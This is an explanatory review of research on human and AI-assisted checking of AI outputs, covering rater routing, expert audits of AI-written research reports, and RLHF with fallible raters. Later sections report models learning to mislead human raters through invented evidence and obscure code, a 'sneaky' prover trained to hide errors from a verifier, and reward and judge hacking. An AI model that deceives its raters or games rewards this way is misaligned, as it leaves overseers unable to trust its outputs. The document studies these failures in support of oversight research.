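Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) found a milder result in *Show me the evidence*. They showed 208 people an AI's verdicts on claims from fact-checking websites, along with the AI's certainty and two source documents they could click to open. Some raters also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty. In every condition, raters said the documents were the most useful source, though they used them less when they had an explanation. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language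 Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that includes this experiment, explanations did not increase over-reliance, and raters often used the documents to recognize when a persuasive explanation was misleading.

This is compatible with the results at Google DeepMind. Every rater in Warren's experiment saw the AI's verdict, so the comparison shows the effect of adding an explanation to the verdict, but not how raters would have judged without the verdict. The raters could also easily express doubt, because the alternative to using the AI's verdict was to ask for more research.

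### Was it the evidence or the practice?

Jain and colleagues had too few ratings per sentence in the second wave for a useful majority vote, so they repeated the test of quoted evidence with more raters per sentence. These raters' majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 doubtful sentences. Combining their votes with the AI's verdicts on the rest gave 91.3% accuracy, two percentage points more than the combination with unaided raters.

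The two-point gain comes from comparing different raters at different times. The unaided votes came from the first wave, and the votes with evidence came later, from a pool that included everyone who had taken part before. By then, many had practised the task, and those who chose to return may have been better at it from the start. The published significance test (p = 0.001) makes chance an unlikely explanation for the gain, but it does not rule out practice.

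Something besides the evidence probably improved the later majority votes. In the second wave, where the groups worked at about the same time, evidence raised individual accuracy from 67.3% to 73.3%. As a rough estimate, if five raters erred independently, this rise would lift the accuracy of their majority vote from about 80% to 88%, a gain of eight points. The actual votes, 71.3% without help and 84.5% with evidence, are 13 points apart. Real raters also share many of their errors, so voting should magnify the difference in individual accuracy less than it does in this estimate.

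A third wave was a better test because the team launched all four groups together. One group worked without help, one saw quoted evidence, and two saw full reports with verdicts, one with confidence scores and one without. The raters came from the same pool and were more experienced by then.

| Wave and help | Individual accuracy on the 280 | Combined with the AI, all 1,918 |
|---|---|---|
| First wave, no help | – | 89.3% |
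| Second wave, no help | 67.3% | – |
| Second wave, evidence | 73.3% | – |
| Repeat, evidence | 75.1% | 91.3% |
| Third wave, no help | 74.1% | 90.3% |
| Third wave, evidence | – | 90.5% |
| Third wave, full report with verdicts and confidence | 70.0% | 88.9% |

The last column uses majority votes. Experienced raters without help reached 90.3%, half of the two-point gain, with fewer ratings per sentence than the earlier votes used. Evidence added another 0.2 points, or about four sentences. The remaining 0.8 points, from 90.5% to 91.3%, may come largely from the larger number of votes.

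Quoted evidence seems to have helped raters who were new to the task, but they did about as well without it once they had experience. Full reports with verdicts and confidence scores lowered individual accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0% (p = 0.004). Raters who have become good at the task lose more accuracy by deferring to an AI that is right on only 60.5% of these sentences.

Across all sentences, individual raters without help improved from 75.1% in the first wave to 82.7% in the third. The majority vote reached 85.8% in the third wave, but the size of its improvement is unclear because the paper gives both 80.6% and 84.7% for the first.

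It is unclear what the raters had learned, or from whom. Some had worked on fact-checking for other teams at Google DeepMind. Others had seen the AI's reports in an earlier wave, and people could join more than one group in the third wave. Some of the "unaided" raters may therefore have picked up search habits from the assistant. To separate these causes, the team would have had to assign raters randomly to practise with or without help, then test everyone alone.

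An AI assistant may not teach people to spot misinformation on their own. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed participants over several weeks and found that they judged misinformation 21 percentage points more accurately during conversations with an AI. By the fourth week, however, their accuracy on new items that they judged alone immediately after a conversation had fallen by 15.3 points, mostly because they had become worse at spotting fakes. The AI tried to persuade participants of a verdict, and nobody seems to have run the same test with quotations alone.

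### Whether any time was saved

Fan's briefs and Si's explanations made raters faster. The help in the Google DeepMind experiments did not.

| Wave | Ratings per hour | Time per rating | Sentences | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25.2 | 2 min 23 s | all 1,918 | no help |
| Second | 14.2 | 4 min 14 s | the 611 with confidence up to 0.75 | one without help, nine with |
| Repeat with evidence | 14.8 | 4 min 3 s | the same 611 | evidence |
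| Third | 13.0 | 4 min 37 s | all 1,918 | one without help, three with |

The drop after the first wave does not measure the effect of help, because the second wave contained only hard sentences and the figures for both later waves average groups with and without help. A fairer comparison is within the second wave, where every form of help made raters slower. Raters given only search results took longest. Quoted evidence also slowed raters considerably, possibly because they followed the links and read the sources.

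The difference from the earlier studies probably comes from what the help replaced. Raters read ChatGPT's explanations instead of ten long passages, and Fan's briefs replaced some searching. Jain's raters could search the web with or without the AI's report, and the report gave them more to read.

Routing, however, saves a lot of work. The first wave collected about 5.5 usable ratings per sentence. At 25.2 ratings an hour, collecting that many for all 1,918 sentences would take about 420 hours. Rating only the 280 doubtful ones would take about 60 hours at the same speed, or nearly 110 at the second wave's slower pace. But using the AI alone would require no raters, so each of the 30 additional correct sentences takes at least two hours of human work.

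### Routing on other tasks

Two later projects involving Jain tested whether routing works more widely. The first, by Xu and colleagues, found almost no gain from routing, because the AI's confidence poorly predicted its mistakes. The second and larger project, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), collected judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items covering factual questions, reasoning, bias, deception and unsafe actions by AI agents.

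A vote of three unaided raters was right, and Claude Sonnet wrong, on 12.7% of the items. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78.0%, against 65.3% for the model alone, but no actual rule came close to that gain. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and source of human answers. Even with the best rule for each combination, chosen after seeing the test results, the average score was 0.3 points below that of the raters or the model alone, whichever was better.

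The help they tested had the same weakness as verdicts in the earlier experiment. One group of raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale. The researchers randomized the order and hid the model's confidence to discourage raters from deferring to its first choice. On items that Sonnet got wrong, the raters' vote was right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% with the candidates. On items it got right, their accuracy was 7.3 percentage points higher with the candidates. The researchers did not assign raters to these conditions as a controlled experiment, so differences between the groups could explain part of these results.

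On the set of factual questions closest to Jain's task, the candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 points. The model that wrote them could not search the web, while the AI in the comparison could, so raters saw conclusions without reliable research behind them. Shi and colleagues did not test showing raters only quotations, without conclusions, which had helped in 2025.

Also, the AI rater in the 2025 study came from a model generation that is now old, and newer models leave people less to correct on simple factual questions. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, Xu and colleagues measured accuracy of 98.3% for GPT-5-mini and 81.7% for a majority vote of people. Even a perfect rule for choosing between the two could add at most 1.7 points to the model's score, and only if the majority vote was right on every question the model missed.

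## Experts auditing long research reports

A sentence in an AI-written research report is harder to check than a simple fact because it may depend on several scientific papers. A single difficult claim can take hours to check, and a report can contain hundreds of claims. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested whether experts can check such reports in *DeepFact*. Experts working alone did poorly on claims with known answers, but they did much better when an AI disputed their labels and they decided whether it was right.

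### The experts and their reports

The raters were PhD students in five fields, including control theory, public health and education. Each had published as first author in the area they checked. The team chose students because professors in an earlier trial were often less familiar with fine details.

Each expert wrote six research questions. Three AI systems wrote reports answering them, and the expert picked the report from each system that they felt most confident checking. The main test covers 15 reports, which implies about five experts.

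The team sampled about 40 claims per report, favouring those that were central to the argument or that an automatic checker had flagged as doubtful. Experts labelled each sentence as supported, contradictory or inconclusive. They judged it against the wider scientific literature, since a cited paper may be outdated or disputed. A sentence failed if any detail in it was unsupported.

An in-house trial suggested that adding a second expert would not help much. Experts were slower and less accurate when a report was even slightly outside their speciality. For example, a specialist in training language models by reinforcement learning struggled with a report on how models retrieve documents. Second raters from a neighbouring speciality often deferred to the first rater, which raised agreement without making the labels more accurate.

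### Claims with known answers

The main test had 621 claims, including 143 hidden tests whose answers the team already knew. Experts knew that there were hidden tests and that they had to pass them to receive full pay, but they didn't know which claims were the tests.

The team had planted errors in 120 of the 143 claims, imitating mistakes it had seen AI systems make. One altered sentence credited each of two papers on antibiotic resistance with the other's finding. Another changed a rate of about one gene per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300. A third misreported a study of people learning a language with an app. The study had found that persistence was one of the factors associated with better listening scores, but the altered sentence called it the primary factor. All three sentences read smoothly, so an expert had to know the sources or look them up to catch the error.

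The other 23 claims were true. Each was a narrow statement, such as a single statistic, that the team had confirmed in the cited source. When Huang and colleagues later revealed the 143 answers, the experts agreed with all but one.

Working alone, the experts judged 87 of the 143 claims correctly, or 60.8%, although they had reported high confidence.

### How an AI disputes a label

The team then used a procedure it calls audit-then-score, in which an AI verifier checks every claim. When the verifier disagrees with a claim's current label, it submits its own verdict with evidence and reasoning. The expert compares this with the case for the current label and changes the label only if the AI's case is stronger. The team scores the verifier after these changes, and a stronger verifier then disputes the revised labels.

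Amazon Science's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* explains why auditing should be easier than labelling. An expert labelling from scratch has to find the evidence, interpret it and reach a judgement, while an auditor can compare two finished cases.

The first verifier was SmolAgents, a general search agent running on GPT-4.1. The other two were versions of DeepFact-Eval, which the team built for this task. DeepFact-Eval reads the whole report for context, searches the web and summarises the documents it finds. It then asks follow-up questions about details the summaries left out, and can search again if it needs more evidence. The experts knew that both the AI's verdicts and their own labels contained mistakes, but not how good each verifier was.

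| Round | AI verifier | Expert accuracy | Correct, of 143 | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | – | 60.8% | 87 | 621 | 65.5% |
| First audit | SmolAgents, GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 115 | 361 | 21.1% |
| Second audit | DeepFact-Eval, GPT-4.1 | 85.3% | 122 | 247 | 7.7% |
| Third audit | DeepFact-Eval, GPT-5 | 90.9% | 130 | 182 | 5.7% |

### Who was right in the first audit

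Huang and colleagues published a breakdown of the test claims by whether the expert and the AI were right. Its totals match the first audit, and its percentages convert to these counts:

| Expert before the audit | AI verifier | Claims | Expert right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |
| All | | 143 | 115 |

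The AI alone was right on 104 of the 143 claims (72.7%). After the audit, the experts were more accurate than both baselines, beating the AI alone by nearly eight percentage points and their own earlier labels by almost 20. Most raters in the experiments with chat assistants did not beat both baselines.

The experts' accuracy rose from 62% to 92% where the AI was right and fell from 59% to 49% where it was wrong. They relied on the AI too much in some cases, but this lost only four correct labels, while the AI's arguments led them to fix 32 wrong ones. The raters at Google DeepMind who saw an AI's reasoning and verdicts lost more accuracy where it was wrong and gained less where it was right, but they were not specialists and had not committed to an answer first.

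In one of the project's computer-science reports, a human checker caught an error that DeepFact-Eval had missed. The report stated that some researchers had proposed training special reward models to evaluate long texts. DeepFact-Eval accepted this because the cited paper attributed such a proposal to earlier work. The checker looked up the earlier work and found that it had used existing language models as judges and trained no reward model.

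The table's fourth row shows zero because claims are reviewed again only when the expert and the AI disagree, so nobody rechecks a mistake they share. With each claim labeled simply supported or unsupported, the first audit produced 63 disputes, and the experts settled 51 of them correctly (81%). Had they settled all 63 correctly, 127 of the 143 labels would have been right (89%), and the 16 mistakes shared with the AI would have remained. Raising that limit takes a verifier that makes different mistakes. The later verifiers evidently did, because only 13 wrong labels remained after the third audit, so at least three of those 16 shared mistakes had been corrected.

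### Whether the experts still help a stronger AI

If an AI verifier is right with probability q and experts respond to it as they did in the first audit, their accuracy will be

0.923q + 0.487(1 − q).

This is higher than q only when q is below about 86%. If the verifier were more accurate than that, a developer would get more accurate labels by accepting all its verdicts, unless the experts also became better at spotting its mistakes.

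The last verifier may have been close to that point. DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 scored 87.2% on all 621 claims, while the experts scored 90.9% on the 143 test claims after auditing it. These scores don't show that the experts were better, because the reference answer for the other 478 claims was the experts' own final label, settled after they read this verifier's arguments. A fair comparison would use the verifier's score on the 143 test claims alone. If that was also about 91%, the experts' last round only brought their labels up to the verifier's level.

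Huang and colleagues also replaced the expert with an AI auditor. Whenever one AI audited another's verdicts, the resulting verdicts were more accurate than the originals. The researchers plan to use AI auditors for most future updates and experts for periodic checks.

### What the checking cost

The whole project took more than 400 expert-hours, including in-house work on 323 claims from computer-science reports. Across all 944 claims, the average was about 25 minutes per claim over all rounds. If both sets of claims took similar amounts of time, experts spent about 17 minutes on each claim when working alone. The 60.8% therefore comes from experts with limited time, who might do much better with an afternoon for each difficult claim. Even at 17 minutes per claim, a report with 300 claims would take one expert 85 hours.

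Audits were quicker, taking roughly nine minutes per claim in the first round and five in each of the later two, based on dividing each round's share of the time by the number of claims. The three audits together added 53% to the time the experts had already spent. The experts were faster partly because they had grown familiar with the reports, so an expert who began with an audit would probably be slower.

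A developer could also audit fewer disputes. Huang and colleagues replayed their data as though experts had reviewed only a random share of the disputes in each round. Final accuracy would have been 89.5% if experts had reviewed three-quarters of the disputes, and 85.3% if they had reviewed half. In another test, changing a label only when an AI auditor agreed with the expert made the final result worse by one claim.

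The AI's share of the work was cheap. DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 cost $1.16 per claim. Checking ten related claims together cut that to 21 cents per claim, but accuracy fell from 83.4% to 76.3%. Experts earned about $30 an hour, so 17 minutes of an expert's time cost around $8.50.

### How much the experts really improved

The test claims were skewed toward unsupported ones. If the team scored experts as it scored the AI verifiers, counting both "contradictory" and "inconclusive" as unsupported, someone who marked every test claim unsupported would have scored 84%, which is higher than the experts scored after the first audit. Only 27% of the remaining claims in the main test, including the 23 true ones with known answers, were unsupported.

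Experts could therefore have raised their scores simply by becoming more suspicious, as two hypothetical raters illustrate.

| | Errors caught | True claims accepted | Score on the 143 test claims | Accuracy if 27% of claims are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting rater | 57% | 80% | 61% | 74% |
| Suspicious rater | 95% | 60% | 89% | 69% |

The suspicious rater looks far better on the test but would be less accurate on the claims that the AI systems actually wrote.

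The published totals show that the experts got better at catching planted errors, not just at recognising true claims. Working alone, they misjudged 56 test claims. Only 23 of the test claims were true, so they must have accepted at least 33 of the 120 planted errors. After the third audit they misjudged 13 claims, so they accepted at most 13 planted errors. Their false acceptance rate on planted errors therefore fell from at least 27.5% to at most 10.8%. Their final false alarm rate is much less certain, because they could have rejected anywhere from none to 13 of the 23 true claims.

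It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the AI. The same experts rechecked the same claims for up to four rounds, and no comparison group rechecked them without an AI, so the experts might have found some of the planted errors anyway. The team's significance test gives a gain of 4.9 points for the last audit, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 7.9, but it treats the 15 reports as independent even though only about five people checked them.

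Planted errors may also be easier to catch than natural ones, a problem that *Counting the Bandages* (2026) raises about such tests in general. In that case, even 60.8% would overstate the ability of the unaided experts.

Working alone, Huang's experts still did better than peer reviewers usually do, catching between 53% and 73% of the planted errors. Reviewers in controlled trials found only a quarter to a third of the errors or weaknesses that experimenters had inserted into a manuscript, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026). The experts had an easier task, though, because each knew which sentence to judge, while a peer reviewer has to find the problem in a whole paper. Reviewers can miss even errors that a quick search would expose. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) cites a check of 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning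 conference, which found that at least 50 contained fabricated citations that three to five reviewers had overlooked.

### Labels that the AI helped to write

The labels that audit-then-score produces are also used to test other fact-checkers, and they may favour a system that helped revise them. DeepFact-Eval scored 83.4% on the final labels, and the best competing system scored 69.1%. But DeepFact-Eval had argued for many changes to those labels, and most of its competitors had no chance to do so. If it sometimes persuaded experts to accept a wrong label, that label would count in its favour. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated updates can tune the labels to a verifier's style, and they plan a new expert audit whenever updates have changed more than 5% of the labels.

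They also tried DeepFact-Eval on three older sets of claims and rechecked cases where its verdict differed from the existing label. In one set, made up of answers to experts' questions, experts who saw neither the verdict nor the label agreed with DeepFact-Eval on 28 of 30 disputed claims. This is good evidence that the old labels contain mistakes. It is weaker evidence of DeepFact-Eval's overall accuracy, because rechecking only disagreements can raise its score but never lower it, and misses claims that both DeepFact-Eval and the old label got wrong.

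### Errors that nobody disputes

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) gives some idea of how many errors stay hidden in this way. An AI verifier had accepted 14,274 claims drawn from answers about European heart guidelines. Experts checked 100 of them blind and found five wrong. Two of the five gave a heart-rate threshold as 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170, another put a recommendation in a stronger class than the guideline does, and none was invented outright.

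Claims that a second AI judge disputed were wrong 27.3% of the time, compared with 2.2% for claims picked at random, so an expert with limited time should clearly start with the disputed ones. But the study estimates that 3.2% of all accepted claims are wrong, which implies that only about 4% were disputed and that roughly two-thirds of the errors are in undisputed claims. That fraction is based on just five errors, so it could easily be far off. Still, an expert who checked only disputed claims would probably miss many errors, so experts should also spend some time checking claims at random.

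Random checks take a lot of work when errors are rare. *Counting the Bandages* recommends stopping a review only after about 3/q checks with no errors, where q is the highest acceptable error rate. If that rate is 1%, reviewers need about 300 error-free checks.

AI screening can also reduce the number of bad outputs that reach an expert. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) use one step to search a proposed solution for errors and another to discard trivial or imaginary objections. On competition and research problems, this cut the number of invalid solutions people had to review by an average of 46% compared with voting methods, when each method lost the same small share of valid solutions. This figure does not measure how accurately people judge the solutions that remain.

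### Research whose records are missing

Experts checking a literature report can look up the papers behind it. When an AI system has also run the experiments, much of the evidence is in its code and logs. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, audited four such systems, including one of their own. They checked whether a cited source supported the idea attributed to it, whether the code that ran matched the method described, and whether the results supported the conclusion. In one case where the code didn't match the method, a system had proposed an addition to an existing model but tested a replacement for it.

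An automated audit with a fixed budget left 198 of 706 such checks undecided. GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 model from OpenAI, then searched more widely. It found support in 135 of those cases and a mismatch in 35, and left 28 unresolved.

People reviewed 20 selected checks, kept the automated label in 14, and changed the other six in the claim's favour. In five of those six, reviewers recovered records of the experiment that the automated audit had lacked, which illustrates how an auditor can mistake a missing record for a faulty claim. In the sixth, they decided that the claim attributed less to its source than the audit had assumed. The 14 out of 20 can't be used to estimate the AI auditor's accuracy, because the team selected the cases and gave reviewers more evidence than the auditor had.

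*Beyond fabrication* (2026) found the same problem with numbers in papers by nine AI research agents. Most unsupported numbers were real values that the agents had attached to the wrong experiment, measure or run. A rater who only checked that a number appeared somewhere in the agent's files would accept almost all of them. A program that traced each number to its origin was usually right when it certified a claim, but most of the claims it failed to certify could also be traced.

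Access to records of the work can matter more than the care an auditor takes. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an audit of AI-run research that used a balanced set of sound and flawed cases. The audit was 53.7% accurate from the manuscript alone, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, and 81.5% accurate with records of the work.

### Omissions and vague claims

Checking each claim against its source is not enough to approve a report. In *DealsFlow* (2026), two reviewers rated 240 cited claims in 20 AI-written reports on possible venture-capital investments. They found 84.2% of the claims fully supported, yet 14 of the 20 reports needed correcting. The reviewers also found nine important issues that the reports had not mentioned. An auditor who only settled disputes about existing sentences, as Huang's experts did, would have had no occasion to raise them.

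The two reviewers agreed on 92.9% of the claims, with a kappa of 0.75. Experts in *NewsBench* (2026), who judged claims in AI-written news reports, agreed much less. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was 0.47 on one set of claims and 0.39 on another. One claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. Experts can read the same government statements and still disagree on whether they add up to "most". The project's top tier of experts settled the final labels, so a rater's measured error rate on such claims depends partly on how strictly those few people read a word like "most".

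## Training a model against raters who cannot check everything

Huang's experts audited reports that did not change in response to their verdicts, and nearly all the other experiments also tested raters on fixed outputs. But in RLHF, the model learns to produce more of whatever raters approve, including outputs whose flaws they miss. The project on summaries of novels did train a model on judgements of parts, but nobody trained a second model on judgements of whole books for comparison.

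### How training selects for overlooked flaws

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, 700 of them correctly. Raters reject 200 of the wrong answers and approve the other 800 answers, including 100 wrong ones whose flaws they overlook. If the developer then trains the model to win approval, it can gain only on the 200 questions whose answers raters rejected. Training will improve the model if it can learn to answer those questions correctly. If it can't, it can win more approval only with wrong answers of the kind raters overlook.

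| | Before training | After training, in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 700 | 700 |
| Wrong answers whose flaw raters notice | 200 | 0 |
| Wrong answers whose flaw raters overlook | 100 | 300 |
| Answers approved | 80% | 100% |
| Raters' accuracy | 90% | 70% |
| False acceptance rate | 33% | 100% |

The raters are as careful as before, but they are less accurate because the answers have changed. A developer who tracked only the raters' approval would think the model had become perfect.

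Training can also replace correct answers with wrong ones. Suppose the flawed tenth of a model's answers sounds slightly more convincing than the rest, perhaps because those answers contain invented statistics. A rater who reads one random answer has a 10% chance of getting a flawed one. If the developer has the model write ten answers and keeps the most convincing, the chance of keeping a flawed one is

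1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

Assistance that halves the number of flaws raters miss would reduce both problems, but only if it still helps raters catch the flaws that training favours.

### Approval rises and correctness does not

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one small model to answer questions about QuALITY passages and another to write Python programs for problems from the APPS benchmark. The first model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Raters had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them. They had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the benchmark's own tests, about 34 per problem.

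After a trial, the team removed recruits who were careless or agreed blindly with the model, keeping 35 of 45 for the passages and 10 of 20 for the programs. Raters judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which, and never saw the same question twice.

Asking people to rate every output during training would have been too expensive, so the team used automatic substitutes. For the passages, one reward model was trained on raters' judgements from the debate experiment by Khan and colleagues, and another on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers. For the programs, the model being trained earned a reward by passing the two easiest tests, because raters in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with raters' verdicts. The correlation between one rater and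 another was 0.63, and between raters and true correctness it was 0.49.

| | Passages, reward from debate judgements | Passages, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False acceptance rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Raters who made more errors after training | 71% | 76% | 90% |

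Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The false acceptance rate rose by about 24 percentage points on the passages and 18 on the programs. Wen and colleagues calculated this rate using only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it missed can't explain the rise. With the first reward model, raters did worse than chance.

Raters put in at least as much effort after training as before. They used the full three minutes on the passages both times, and on the programs they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds on average, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

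### What the trained models did differently

Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often easy to recognize as wrong, for instance because the model defended one option and then switched to the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case the model argued that redirecting funds to open-access journals would bring publishers more money, and supported this with quoted figures for the benefit to the British and American economies. Those figures did not measure publishers' income, but the rater wrote that the "statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

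The trained model's programs were harder to read because they had more tangled logic and fewer separate functions. Raters therefore relied more on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. One such program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but usually failed the first test a rater tried. Like the people who searched online for mistakes in GPT-4's answers, these raters had reason to feel more confident because they had looked for a problem and found none.

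Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward and had raters judge answers to 160 of the same questions. Correctness improved, and the false acceptance rate rose much less than with the flawed rewards. Raters were often unsure about the answers on the passages, because this reward did not depend on how well the model argued. The comparison suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused most of the damage.

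### Objections about time and the reward

Three minutes is very little time for a passage of about 5,000 tokens. The limit can't explain the rise in errors by itself, because it was the same before and after the model was trained. But with half an hour, raters might have caught the invented quotations, and errors might have risen much less. Wen and colleagues did not test other limits. They defend this one by noting that developers often use feedback from anonymous visitors who spend about a minute on a judgement.

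*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* raises a more serious objection. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models for the passage task were not given the passages. The models could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. Raters in Khan's debates at least had verified quotations.

The model being trained also saw only about the first 482 tokens of each passage. In a check that Chandna and colleagues ran with GPT-4o, this was not enough to determine the answer in about 88% of cases. Since the model usually could not find the answer and the reward could not detect a correct one, the model had little to learn from training except persuasion.

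They then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward. With the original set-up, the reward again rose but correctness did not. Next they gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance and did not fall.

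The original team replied that they had built the flaws into the reward deliberately, to imitate raters who have no time to check a long article, and that they had never instructed or directly rewarded a model to deceive people. They added that developers with little computing power often have to shorten texts.

The reply is a reasonable defence of studying flawed rewards, but the published paper had described its training as standard, and a developer would normally let the model read the text it is answering questions about. The size of the effect on the passages is therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. This criticism applies less to the programming result, because its reward resembled what raters did. However, the programming set-up cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. The result also came from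 only ten raters, and the rise in errors was barely significant (p = 0.049).

Chandna and colleagues used no human raters, so they did not test whether people would still accept more of the corrected model's wrong answers. The corrected model was 72% accurate, so at most 28 of every 100 outputs could be both wrong and approved. In the original experiment, about 35 of every 100 were both wrong and approved, if roughly half the answers were wrong and raters accepted 70% of those. Better training can therefore reduce the number of wrong answers that raters approve, even if the remaining errors are harder to spot.

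### Training solutions that a weaker checker can verify

Outputs can become harder to check even when training doesn't use raters' judgments. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-4-family model on grade-school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct final answers. Its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. Raters, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution, made nearly twice as many errors as on solutions from less heavily trained models, according to OpenAI's summary of the project, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

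The team's remedy was to reward solutions that a much weaker model could verify. The weaker model, called the verifier, used about a thousandth of the computing power that went into pretraining the stronger one, called the prover. Each round of training had two stages:

1. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, including those from earlier rounds.
2. The prover received instructions to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". When helpful, it had to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept. When sneaky, it had to write incorrect solutions that the verifier would accept.

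In the version that worked best, the reward depended on s, the amount by which the verifier's score for a solution exceeded the average for the same problem and role:

- s, if s was positive and the solution was correct for a helpful prover or incorrect for a sneaky one
- −s, if s was positive but the solution did not suit the role
- −1, if s was zero or negative

The sneaky solutions revealed which flaws the verifier was missing. Once the verifier learned to reject these solutions, the prover had to find new ones. In effect, this training corrected the verifier's blind spots, whereas ordinary RLHF can exploit raters' blind spots without correcting them.

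For the main test, 75 raters made 15,983 judgements on balanced sets of correct and incorrect solutions. The team left out four people whose results were indistinguishable from guessing. Over successive rounds, raters judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, they judged them about as well as solutions from before training, while the model had become substantially better at mathematics.

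But the model gained only about half as much accuracy as it did when the team rewarded correct answers alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. They think they may have overstated it, because the same text had to be both the model's working and its explanation to the reader. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) separates the two by training a second model to rewrite finished solutions to be easier to check. This made solutions easier to follow without lowering accuracy, but the improvement was qualitative, and the paper leaves human tests to future work.

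### How far this answers the objection

The method requires problems with known answers, because both the verifier's training and the prover's reward depend on whether a solution is correct. Developers who have those answers can already avoid rewarding wrong solutions, so the method mainly keeps the solutions readable. A research report or a summary of a novel has no answer key, so developers would have to hope that a model trained to write checkable mathematics would also write checkable reports and summaries. Kirchner and colleagues used only one set of problems and did not test this.

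In a version closer to ordinary RLHF, the prover's reward was just the verifier's score. The verifier became harder to fool, but raters did not judge the solutions significantly more accurately from one round to the next. This was a pilot study with ten raters, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result.

The same pilot study suggests a risk, because raters became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors as training continued. In one problem, a child is three years old, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. An early sneaky solution correctly gave Shawna's age as 9 but then claimed that 5 × 9 = 36. A later one multiplied the child's age by five instead of three, which made the father 75 instead of 45. All its arithmetic was correct, so a rater who didn't check it against the question would miss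 the mistake.

The helpful and sneaky provers were the same model with different instructions, so training produced a model that could both explain its work clearly and hide errors well. Such a model may be useful for testing raters or training critics, but a developer who released it would have to be sure it stayed in the helpful role.

### The missing experiment

The most direct reply to the objection would be to show that models trained with assisted raters turn out better. McAleese and colleagues say the ideal test of their critic, CriticGPT, would be to train one model on judgements from raters who see critiques and another on judgements from raters who don't, then compare the code the two models write. They considered this too expensive, so they assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model. They acknowledged that it might not, because critiques can remove some human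 biases but introduce new ones. If raters consistently follow a critic's mistakes, training on their judgements may do more harm than if their mistakes were scattered.

The test is expensive because it takes so much rater time. Wen's first reward model was trained on 8,525 judgements. Unaided raters in the CriticGPT project needed about 50 minutes per review. At that rate, each group of raters would need roughly 7,100 hours to make as many judgements, although choosing between two answers would be quicker. The experiment would also need a third model, trained only on the critic's verdicts, to show whether the raters had added anything.

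As of late 2026, no published study seems to have done this with human raters, and no one seems to have repeated Wen's human tests with newer models or with raters who had help.

### The closest substitutes

Several teams have replaced the human raters with models, which makes the training affordable. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* used a fixed judge model to reward another model for its answers to mathematics problems. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems itself. The model in training began slightly below that level and soon surpassed it, so the judge was supervising a more capable model. The researchers measured the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the actual correctness of the answers, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for guesses. When this correlation fell during training, the model was learning to win undeserved approval. Training through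 debate reduced this problem. The study is close to the missing experiment with human raters, but a model may miss different errors than a person would.

Without such help, model judges are easy to exploit, as *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports for models judging answers to grade-school mathematics problems. The answers that fooled the judges were ordinary wrong solutions with no special trick. This fits the worked example above, in which training only has to make an existing kind of mistake more common.

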